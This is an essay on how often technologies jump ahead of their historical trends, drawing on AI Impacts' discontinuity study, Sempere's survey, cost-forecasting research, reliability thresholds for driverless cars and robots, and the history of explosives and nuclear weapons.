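| Nitroglycerine | 1846 | about 1.5 |
| TNT | 1863 | 1.0 |
| Dynamite | 1866 | about 1.25 |
| RDX | 1898 | 1.6 |

For about nine centuries, nobody had a practical explosive stronger than black powder, the original gunpowder. Then chemists made guncotton and nitroglycerine within about a year of each other, and the strength of the best explosive tripled. At the average rate of progress over the whole thousand years, that increase would have taken about 800 years.

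AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* collected only enough data to measure the jump in 1945. It did not look for jumps of this kind, and it left out many improvements between the years 800 and 1942. Its figures show how narrow the range of chemical explosives was, but they can't show that progress within that range was smooth. On strength alone, explosives support the claim that a worse version existed earlier, but count against the claim that the gap was small. Guncotton came between black powder and nitroglycerine, but it preceded nitroglycerine by only about a year.

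Nitroglycerine was so dangerous that the jump in explosive strength did not lead to an equally sudden change in what people could do. In 1864 an explosion at the Nobel family's works killed Alfred Nobel's youngest brother, Emil, and five other people. The p^n formula also applies here. If each crate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding on its journey, a railway that carries 10,000 crates has a 63% chance of at least one explosion.

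Nobel mixed nitroglycerine with a porous, silica-rich earth to produce dynamite, which was somewhat weaker but reasonably safe to handle. TNT began as a yellow dye, and armies adopted it as an explosive only decades later. It is weaker still, but stable enough to melt and pour into a shell. Even RDX, which British and American forces used widely in the Second World War, was usually mixed with wax or TNT. The strongest chemical explosive of 1945 was less than twice as strong as nitroglycerine, but the explosives people used were far safer, so a chart of relative effectiveness leaves out most of the progress.

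Black powder was useful throughout those nine centuries because its users could make up for its weakness with quantity. By the definition of the scale, two kilograms of it do about the job of one kilogram of TNT. The extra weight hardly matters in a quarry, though it matters a great deal in a shell. (The comparison is not exact, because black powder burns very fast instead of detonating. It therefore pushes rock apart more than it shatters it.)

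Weaker explosives could be better value. AI Impacts estimates that in 1920 the explosive energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 if it came from TNT and about $5,600 if it came from ammonium nitrate, which is less than half as strong (both in 2014 dollars). Bomb makers in both world wars mixed the two. So for many purposes a worse explosive was nearly as useful as a better one, or more useful for the money, which supports the third part of the claim.

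### Robots where mistakes are cheap

Two kilograms of weak explosive can replace one kilogram of strong explosive, but adding more machines doesn't make up for their mistakes in the same way. For example, two cars that each crash once a week can't replace one safe car.

The first industrial robots avoided most mistakes because engineers arranged their surroundings to suit them. In 1961 General Motors began to use Unimate, a mechanical arm that lifted hot castings out of a machine. Each casting was in the same place, so the arm could repeat a fixed movement without sensing where anything was. It would have been useless in a kitchen, but it could do an unpleasant factory job.

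The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002, worked in ordinary homes and made plenty of mistakes. It bumped into chair legs, missed patches of carpet and got stuck under sofas, but its owner could pull it out and start it again.

Whether an unreliable machine is worth using depends on what its mistakes cost. Let V be the value of a success, C the cost of a failure and p the chance of success. The machine is worth running when

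p × V > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + V).

If a clean floor is worth £1 to a cleaning robot's owner, and the trouble of rescuing the robot is equivalent to losing £1, the robot only has to succeed more than half the time to be worth using. If a driverless taxi saves £10 in wages on each successful trip and a serious crash costs £1 million, the taxi has to complete more than 99.999% of its trips without a serious crash.

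Suppose also that engineers make crashes ten times rarer every five years. The last row of the table gives the average gain or loss on each trip, without a human driver:

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per serious crash | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gain per trip | −£99,991 | −£9,990 | −£990 | −£90 | £0 | £9 |

The crash rate falls by the same factor in every period. For the first 20 years it would not be sensible to run the taxi without a driver, but by year 25 it provides 90% of the benefit of a perfect one. Someone could have predicted this well in advance by following the crash rate, but not by counting driverless taxis on the street, since there would have been none for two decades and then a great many.

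### Driverless cars

Real driverless cars also improved for a long time before the public could use them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks remembers a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle finished, and the best got less than eight miles. In the next race, in 2005, five vehicles completed a course of about 130 miles.

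The vehicles improved a great deal in those 18 months, but the long course made the improvement look larger than it was. A vehicle with a 98% chance of getting through each mile has about a 6% chance of finishing 140 miles, while one with a 99.5% chance per mile has about a 50% chance. If several vehicles of the first kind raced in the first year and several of the second kind in the next, the first race could easily have no finishers and the second several.

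A desert race suited crude driverless vehicles because there were no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and a team whose vehicle got stuck lost little more than the prize. Mining companies similarly began to use driverless lorries on their own sites, where they could control who else was on the road. On public roads, the crude vehicles needed a person to supervise them.

Supervision catches mistakes, but it also costs money. A taxi company that pays someone to sit behind the wheel saves nothing on wages, so it has little reason to use a supervised driverless car except to test it. In a private car the supervisor is free, because the owner has to be there anyway. A system that usually keeps the car in its lane but occasionally drifts out can therefore be worth buying years before it could drive alone. But people watch a machine less closely as it gets better, so a driver who has not had to correct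 the steering for a month may not be ready when it goes wrong.

Riding in one driverless car shows very little about how far the technology still has to go. Brooks rode in a predecessor of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012, and it took him onto a highway and back to the office safely. Suppose a car has a serious crash once every 100,000 miles. A passenger who rode in it for 10,000 miles a year would see one every ten years, on average. Brooks says Waymo is now licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. If each drove 100 miles a day with that crash rate, the city would have four serious crashes a day.

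A driverless taxi company has to succeed on almost every trip, whereas a team in the desert had to succeed only once. Progress can therefore be steady between an impressive demonstration and an ordinary service, even if it looks like stagnation from outside. Worse versions of driverless cars did exist, and the gaps between them were probably small, at least in failures per mile. But those versions were almost useless to a passenger who wanted a taxi with no driver.

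### Robots in the home

Humanoid robots have a harder version of the same problem because they can fall over. At the finals of DARPA's Robotics Challenge in 2015, robots guided remotely by people attempted eight tasks, including opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Several robots fell, and only three teams completed all eight tasks. The winning robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it spent less time balancing on two legs.

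Even a robot with a 90% chance of completing each of the eight tasks would finish the whole course only 43% of the time. A robot that falls in a competition loses some time and may need an expensive repair, but one that falls in a home could seriously hurt a small child.

Housework also has many steps. Suppose a robot clears 20 things from the table every evening and has a 99% chance of carrying each one safely. It will drop something about once every five or six evenings. Most families would accept that for spoons but not for wine glasses. The first useful version might clear only the cutlery, or work while someone washing up keeps an eye on it. So people could adopt the same robot gradually for easy jobs but suddenly for difficult ones.

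### How sudden adoption can be

Brooks doubts that even a finished technology spreads suddenly. He thinks a new research idea typically takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then often takes 20 years or more to become widely used, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, took over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. In his view, getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers, because it requires building factories, supply chains and customer support.

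This is a good reason to doubt the simplest version of the taxi example, in which every company switches as soon as the crash rate is low enough. Adoption is spread out further because quiet streets in dry weather become worth serving earlier than icy roads at night. But Brooks's argument is about how quickly a technology spreads after it becomes good enough, and the threshold determines when that spread can begin. A city can go from having no driverless taxis to having some within a few months, and still need decades to replace most of its cars.

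Brooks's evidence is mostly a collection of examples. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people in all his examples had also thought their own time was different. They may well have been wrong, but that does not show the pace is fixed. For example, a company that improves the software in cars it has already sold can skip much of the slow work he describes.

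Shortly before writing the essay, Brooks took a Waymo through San Francisco. The car was supposed to take him home but left him somewhere else, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Waymo can run a service that sometimes makes this mistake because the passenger can walk the rest of the way.

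## How often technology has jumped ahead of its trend

In the 1840s the strength of the best explosive tripled within about a year. Mechanical calculators, by contrast, improved in small steps for a century. Finding out how common such jumps are requires a rule for identifying them and a count across many technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in 2020, provides both for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

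### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a jump is the number of years by which an advance came early:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the best value of a metric was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but it took five, so the development is 95 years ahead of the trend.

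The formula subtracts the elapsed years, so a technology that stalls and then catches up with its trend has not jumped. If the record had stayed at 600 for a hundred years before going to 800, the size of the jump would be zero, because the old trend would have predicted 800 for that date. People at the time would still have seen a century's progress arrive at once.

Many metrics grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For these, the formula uses ratios:

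size in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ past yearly growth rate − years elapsed

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest past value to the first, divided by the years between them. Suppose the metric in the example had taken a century to rise from 400 to 600. A straight-line trend would rise two units a year, making the jump 95 years, while an exponential trend would grow about 0.41% a year, making it 66 years. For a rising metric, the exponential trend always gives the smaller jump because its yearly gains increase over time.

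In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 mph, only a few months after the previous record. The record had risen by about 16 mph a year since 1903, so AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump of 19 years' progress.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. A *large robust discontinuity* is a jump that is both large and robust. Researchers judge robustness by eye, and many jumps fail because the earlier data are too sparse or noisy to extrapolate.

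### Ten thousand years early, or 54

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also leaves the shape and starting point of each trend to the researcher's judgement. The researchers use a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly follow something else, and lean towards the exponential when in doubt. They calculate the past rate from only the first and last points of the trend, so the choice of first point can greatly change the result.

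The Eiffel Tower is the most extreme example. It was 300 metres tall when it opened in 1889. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* compares it with both the tallest structure built before it and the tallest still standing at the time.

| | Tallest ever built | Tallest then standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trend starts | about 10,000 BC, at 5 m | 1874, at 147.3 m |
| Last record before the tower | 1884, at 169.3 m | 1884, at 169.3 m |
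| Past rate | 1.4 cm a year | 2.2 m a year |
| Size of the jump | about 9,450 years | about 54 years |

The Eiffel Tower beat the Washington Monument by 131 metres in both columns. The columns differ because some of the tallest medieval spires collapsed or burned down, which lowered the record for structures still standing. Lincoln Cathedral had reached 160 metres in 1311, and nobody built anything taller for 573 years, but later builders could set new records for standing structures without matching it. That list therefore has several entries from the years just before the Eiffel Tower, and AI Impacts used them to start a new and much steeper trend.

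With an exponential curve from 10,000 BC to 1884, the jump would be about 1,900 years. All these figures are arithmetically correct, but the very large ones mostly reflect how slowly people built upwards for twelve thousand years, which would have been little help to an engineer in 1885. AI Impacts does not count the 10,000-year jump as robust, because there was so little continuing progress before the tower. It does count the 54-year jump as robust, though it notes that the trend has only four points. The Eiffel Tower is therefore not on its list of large robust jumps.

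The land speed record is a milder case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of more than ten years when one straight line is fitted to the whole history, but four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when several lines are used. Jet-powered cars arrived in 1963. The record was rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet-powered car appeared, and by 164 mph a year from then until the end of 1965.

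If the speed record has been rising by 1.8 mph a year, a car that beats last year's record by 20 mph is ten years ahead of the trend. To be equally far ahead when the record is rising by 164 mph a year, a car would have to beat it by about 1,800 mph.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere had a similar problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* when he measured the fastest journeys around the world. In 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 108 minutes and cut the record by 31 hours. The record had been falling by 6.1 hours a year, and about four years had passed since the previous record, so Gagarin was only one year early if the trend was linear. If the record improved by a constant percentage each year, he was 27.5 years early, because his journey was about 18 times as fast and that improvement would have taken over 31 years. Sempere's two estimates for 1931, when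 aeroplanes took the record from ships and trains, are 11 and 40.5 years.

For a falling metric such as journey time, the exponential version gives the larger jump. It is also clearly the better choice here because, as Sempere points out, the straight line would eventually have predicted negative journey times. Other cases are less clear. For nineteenth-century ship sizes, for example, a curve steeper than an exponential reduces one jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

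### Ten large robust jumps

AI Impacts found the following in its 38 trends:

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 10 years and robust | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of all trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Jumps outnumber events because one event can affect several metrics. One Egyptian pyramid, for example, caused jumps in three of the height series. The other nine events behind large robust jumps include the first nuclear weapons, two telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

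Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. On average, they made up only 1.4% of a trend's new data points but about 14% of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38% of progress. Most progress still came from gradual improvement.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year. If that rate were constant, a trend would have about a 1% chance of one in a decade and a 10% chance in a century. The 0.1% figure is the average of each trend's own rate, and pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower one. For example, if one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has none in 10,000, their rates average 0.5% a year, but together they have one jump in 10,100 years, or about 0.01% a year. AI Impacts gives a pooled rate of around 0.02% for its metrics, and warns that a few ancient trends with thousands of poorly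 documented years heavily affect it.

For modern technology the lower figure is probably misleading. Nine of the ten large robust events happened after 1800, and they caused 11 of the 14 jumps. If AI Impacts had data on all 38 trends for the whole 220 years from 1800 to 2020, the rate since 1800 would be 0.13% a year. It had less data than that, so the actual rate is higher. Better records may partly explain why so many of the events fall after 1800. There is no obvious sign that jumps have become more frequent since then. Grace notes that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

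The researchers took many figures from sources they had not verified, including Wikipedia, and expect to have made many small errors. Grace wrote that she would be surprised if corrections to the list of ten large robust events added or removed more than three. Even with three fewer, large robust jumps would be uncommon but not extremely rare.

### Famous inventions on smooth trends

The researchers found no jumps of more than ten years in the performance of particle accelerators, which physicists use to smash particles together. This was true of the energy of each particle, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle gets closer to the speed of light.

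Telecommunications also progressed smoothly on two measures. The researchers multiplied the amount of information a link could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found that the result never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1840 and 2015, from the early telegraph to optical fibre. The total capacity of transatlantic cables made no such jump between 1956 and 2018.

Penicillin does not seem to have brought a clear jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses, although it had looked like a promising candidate. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. An earlier drug already worked so well that people called it a magic bullet. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take, so patients were more likely to accept treatment.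 AI Impacts could not find good figures for the total burden of treatment, including side effects. Its rough history showed no clear jump because treatment was already improving very quickly, with doctors still giving patients mercury until shortly before the earlier drug arrived.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, also has a reputation for changing an industry overnight. AI Impacts estimates that it put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the earlier data are too poor to be confident in that jump. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have been over a thousand years ahead of trend, though this may only be because nobody recorded earlier machines. American cotton production was growing just as quickly before Whitney's gin as after it.

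The printing press shows how the spacing of the data can create jumps. AI Impacts counted the books produced in Western Europe at intervals of 50 or 100 years, and found five jumps between 600 and 1800, four of them larger than a century. When data points are a century apart, even a modest departure from the curve can be a hundred-year jump, so none of the five is robust. The fall in the doubling time for book production, from 104 years to 43, is clearer.

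The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, also had no jump of more than ten years.

### Features jump more than performance

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measured. A *product feature* is a desirable quality of a usable object but not its whole purpose, such as the length of a bridge. A *technical feature* is a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light source. A *performance proxy* is close to the purpose of the product, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

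| | Product features | Technical features | Product performance proxies | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 81% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| Jumps per trend | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Large jumps per trend | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics combined. These figures include jumps that were not robust. The difference roughly fits the earlier argument about investment, which is that companies and their customers keep progress smoothest on the qualities they care about most.

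Some of the 16 product features overlap, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. The four series on the heights of buildings and other structures together contain 25 jumps, and several towers appear in more than one of them. The other 12 features still average four jumps each, so the height series alone do not explain the difference, but ships appear repeatedly among those 12.

The features may also be easier to check. Anyone can look up a bridge's length, but its value for its cost is very hard to reconstruct. AI Impacts tried to measure overall value with only three metrics. It found no jumps in them, but says it was more likely to have missed jumps there.

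The researchers also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the Fairey Delta 2, for instance, the airspeed record rose by 129 mph a year instead of 16. If this pattern is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

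Jumps and changes of rate coincide partly because of the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a metric has been rising by two units a year and starts to rise by 40. After a year it reaches a level that would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so the record counts as 19 years early, although 40 units a year is now normal. The researchers usually recognise a faster trend only from its third point, after two surprising advances in a row. A sudden, lasting acceleration therefore tends to produce a jump in their figures even if no single machine was exceptional. A forecaster could still use the jump as a warning, but counting it and the change of rate as two separate surprises would be a mistake.

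### Trends that people expected to be jumpy

AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward, and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs to collect around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. It then chose those that looked most likely to contain jumps and had usable data, so its trends are not a random sample. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

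AI Impacts says it set out to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen, and that its selection of trends probably skewed the results heavily towards such jumps. It therefore treats its figure of 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain a large robust jump. Ordinary trends may jump much less often, but the true rate could also be higher than 32%, because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

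Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had first believed. Many of the early suggestions had turned out to be cases of smooth progress, and she had taken this as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the team found jumps in places where it had not particularly been looking.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which would be four of the 50, or 8%, a quarter of the share AI Impacts found.

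Sempere's guess can be roughly checked against earlier work by AI Impacts. It had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, nearly all of which Sempere had marked as plausible big jumps, and had found large robust jumps in three. If the same share of his 12 big jumps were large and robust, the sample would contain four or five, which is close to his estimate. But eight cases are too few to settle much, and Sempere warned that someone with his interest in jumps might see too many of them.

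Another difference is that Sempere counts technologies, while AI Impacts counts trends. Robotics counts as one technology but has hundreds of possible metrics, so one might expect broad technologies to contain a jump more often than narrow ones. Sempere looked for this effect and found big jumps in 24% of the broad technologies and 24% of the narrow ones.

Sempere also objected that the test for robustness excludes jumps that happened but are poorly documented. He gave the example of book prices, which fell sharply after printing reached Europe. AI Impacts left this case out because a similarly large fall had come not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Someone who had seen the first fall should have been less surprised by the second. This seems a fair reason to call the trend unclear, but it does not show that the price fell gradually.

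The estimated yearly chance of a big jump depends heavily on the starting date. In Sempere's sample, the average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year. When he excluded printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's start if later, the average was 88 years, or about 1% a year. Both figures cover only technologies that eventually jumped, so the chance for a technology picked at random is lower.

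### What happens when people extrapolate prices

Another way to test for jumps is to extend many trends and see how wrong the forecasts are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of products such as transistors, plastics, beer and solar panels. They gathered 66 series, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each series, they made forecasts from past dates by taking the average yearly change over the previous five years and extending it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

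In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Next year starts from wherever the cost is now, so the shocks accumulate. If the shocks in different years are independent, the size of the errors follows this formula:

average of (error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ inside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the forecaster uses more past data. The typical error ten years ahead is nearly eight times K with five past changes, and a little over four times K with 16.

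The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by accounting for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. The cost of solar modules, for example, had been falling by about 10% a year. With 33 years of data, their method predicts that the cost will fall to about 37% of its starting value in ten years. The typical error is about a factor of two in either direction, which is imprecise but still useful for planning. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

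Farmer and Lafond reported that some trends clearly broke, but that these breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. They also found little sign that extreme shocks were more frequent than a bell curve implies. For solar modules to get ten years ahead of trend in a single year, their price would have to fall by about two thirds. That fall is nearly seven times the usual yearly shock, and would practically never happen if shocks followed a bell curve.

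The cost of aluminium, by contrast, fell by only about 2% a year and fluctuated a good deal. A fall of about a fifth in one year would put it ten years ahead of trend. On the same bell curve, this would happen about once every 160 years even if nobody invented anything. Measuring jumps in years makes them easier to find in slow, noisy trends, which is a good reason for AI Impacts to separate the robust jumps from the rest.

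The two studies seem to disagree about how often rates of progress change. AI Impacts found changes of rate in 15 of its 38 trends. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested in most detail. If rates changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would do better. But many of their series covered only 15 or 20 years, and a rate can easily hold for that long and still change within a century. Farmer and Lafond mention computers as an exception over longer periods, citing Nordhaus, whose figures show the cost of calculation falling much faster after the 1940s than before.

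Other work on similar data has compared this kind of extrapolation with Wright's law, which predicts costs from the number of units made. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues (2013) found the two did about equally well. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a result that Wright's law did slightly better, and that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. If that growth is steady, the logarithmic error is four times as large 20 years ahead as ten years ahead.

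A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. This would be expected if production tends to grow exponentially. If output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs also fall by 20% every three years, and both methods give the same forecast. Knowing how many units manufacturers have made would therefore do little to help forecasters anticipate a jump.

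These results are reassuring about the prices of established products over a decade or two, but less informative about features such as height and range, where AI Impacts found most of its jumps. The price data set is also small for studying such rare events. Its 53 series contain roughly 1,000 yearly figures in total, so at AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, we would expect about one large robust jump among them.

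## Jumps from new physics: nuclear weapons and superconductors

Two of the ten large robust jumps that Grace lists followed discoveries in basic physics. In 1945 the strongest explosive went from about twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about 4,500 times as powerful. In 1987 physicists raised the record temperature for a superconductor, a material that carries electric current with no resistance, from 35 to 93 degrees above absolute zero. Both metrics had risen slowly for decades or centuries, and nobody could have predicted the next value from either trend.

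### How a chain reaction grows

Nuclear weapons depend on *fission*, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus such as uranium's into two smaller ones. A neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, can set it off. The nucleus releases energy as it splits, along with two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the material or end up in nuclei that don't split, and the rest cause further fissions. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, one fission leads to k^n fissions in the nth generation after it. The table starts with 1,000 fissions:

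| k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 117,000 | 13.8 million |

In a bomb, k can be closer to 2, and a generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. A single fission then leads to about 1.2 × 10^24 fissions in the 80th generation, less than a millionth of a second later. Half a kilogram of uranium contains roughly that many atoms.

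The value of k depends on the size of the lump, because neutrons escape through the surface and a small lump has more surface relative to its weight. The *critical mass* is the amount of a given material, in a given shape, at which k reaches 1. Suppose a sphere with half the critical mass has a k of 0.8. A stray neutron that splits one nucleus will cause 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 fissions in total before the chain dies out, far too few to warm the metal noticeably. So half a critical mass gives no explosion, whereas half a stick of dynamite gives about half the explosion of a whole one.

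A bomb also needs more than one critical mass. As the metal heats up it expands, more neutrons escape, and k soon falls below 1 again. Designers therefore have to bring the material well past the threshold before it blows itself apart.

### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had measured about two or more neutrons released per fission. A growing chain reaction (k above 1) was therefore possible in principle, although ordinary uranium absorbs many neutrons without splitting.

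Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University tried to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction, which requires a k of at least 1, with stacks of graphite and uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. In 1941 the group estimated from a small stack that even an infinitely large one would have a k of only 0.87. Purer materials and a better layout brought the estimate above 1 by the summer of 1942. By then the work had moved to Chicago, where the physicists began to build a full-sized pile under the stands of a disused sports ground.

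None of the earlier stacks could keep a reaction going, but they helped physicists predict what a larger one would do. If a source feeds neutrons into a pile with k below 1, the number of neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.9 multiplies the source by 10, a k of 0.99 by 100 and a k of 0.999 by 1,000. The inverse of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so physicists can plot it against the size of the pile and extend the line to zero to find the size at which the pile will go critical. Fermi's group took measurements as the Chicago pile grew and predicted that it would go critical with the 57th layer.

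The prediction was correct. On 2 December 1942 they pulled out the last control rod in stages until k was about 1.0006 and the neutron count was doubling about every two minutes. The pile weighed hundreds of tons and produced about half a watt. It would have been useless as a weapon, but it shared the essential physics of a nuclear weapon.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, spent most of the next two and a half years producing concentrated uranium-235 and plutonium. Its physicists also measured neutron counts in lumps of metal just short of critical, where very small changes mattered. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian accidentally dropped a brick onto a stack he was building around a plutonium core. The brick reflected enough neutrons back into the core to raise k above 1, and the radiation killed him.

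The first test explosion was in July 1945. Park (2023) notes in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* that the weapon was used in war only weeks later. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT.

k rose in small steps, from 0.87 to slightly over 1 in little more than a year, before anyone had a nuclear explosive. People inside the project could follow this progress, but an outsider who kept a list of the world's explosives would have seen no sign of it until August 1945.

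### Four possible causes

The Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by weight, counting the whole 4.7-tonne bomb. This probably understates the jump, because the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive itself. AI Impacts treats the earlier progress as exponential, at a rate that works out at roughly 0.11% a year, and finds that Fat Man came around 7,000 years ahead of the trend. It is still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out gunpowder.

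Grace names four features of nuclear weapons that may help explain the jump: a new source of energy, a threshold, late understanding and massive spending. They all arrived within a few years of each other, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

The new source of energy is clearly necessary. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while fission draws on the much stronger force inside the nucleus. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored in various materials. Compressed hydrogen has the most of any chemical fuel in the table, at 142 megajoules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, tritium, has over 4,000 times as much, with nothing in between. Uranium stores about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so Fat Man achieved less than 0.03% of what the physics allowed and was, by that standard, a very crude first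 version.

But a powerful new source doesn't have to start far ahead. Grace mentions jet cars, which could in principle go much faster than piston-engine cars, although the first ones to beat piston-engine cars were only slightly faster. Nuclear weapons could also have started out slightly better than TNT and improved quickly. She argues that the threshold prevented this, because a bomb needs a critical mass to explode at all. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and made a small effort every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons and then suddenly very powerful ones.

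A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. If the chain reaction in a badly made bomb starts too early, the bomb *fizzles*, blowing itself apart before it releases much energy. The United States later also built the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon with the force of about 10 tons of TNT.

The objection is correct about the total explosion but weakens the claim about explosive power per kilogram less. To stay on the old trend, a bomb as heavy as Fat Man would have had to release the energy of about 9 tons of TNT. A fizzle of 500 tons would still have made it about 100 times as strong as TNT by weight. The Davy Crockett projectile, at about 35 kilograms, was nearly 300 times as strong as TNT by weight. A weak bomb also needs much of the fissile material that a strong one needs, and this material was by far the hardest part to get. The threshold therefore mainly made weak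 nuclear weapons a poor use of this material, rather than impossible.

The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, or roughly 1% of a year's American output at the time. Grace thinks much of that money went toward building the bomb sooner. The project enriched uranium by several methods at once, for example, and other countries' later projects cost much less. The first Soviet, British and Chinese tests, in 1949, 1952 and 1964, still had yields of about 20,000 to 25,000 tons of TNT. This is decent evidence that the spending changed the date of the jump more than its size, though those countries already knew that a bomb would work and wanted a useful one.

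The threshold may have caused some of the spending. Grace compares the situation to toothpaste sold only by the bucket. People would probably still buy a bucket, but most would spend less if small tubes were available.

Late understanding seems to explain the lack of warning better than it explains the size of the jump. If physicists had discovered fission in 1900, governments might have argued about nuclear weapons for decades, but the first one that worked would probably still have been hundreds or thousands of times as strong as TNT. The energy gap made a jump of that size possible, and the threshold removed the reason to start small. AI Impacts puts more weight on the energy gap and expects a similar jump in energy storage density if nuclear fuels ever replace chemical ones.

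### Cheaper explosions or lighter ones

The jump looks very different in dollars. The costs below are AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

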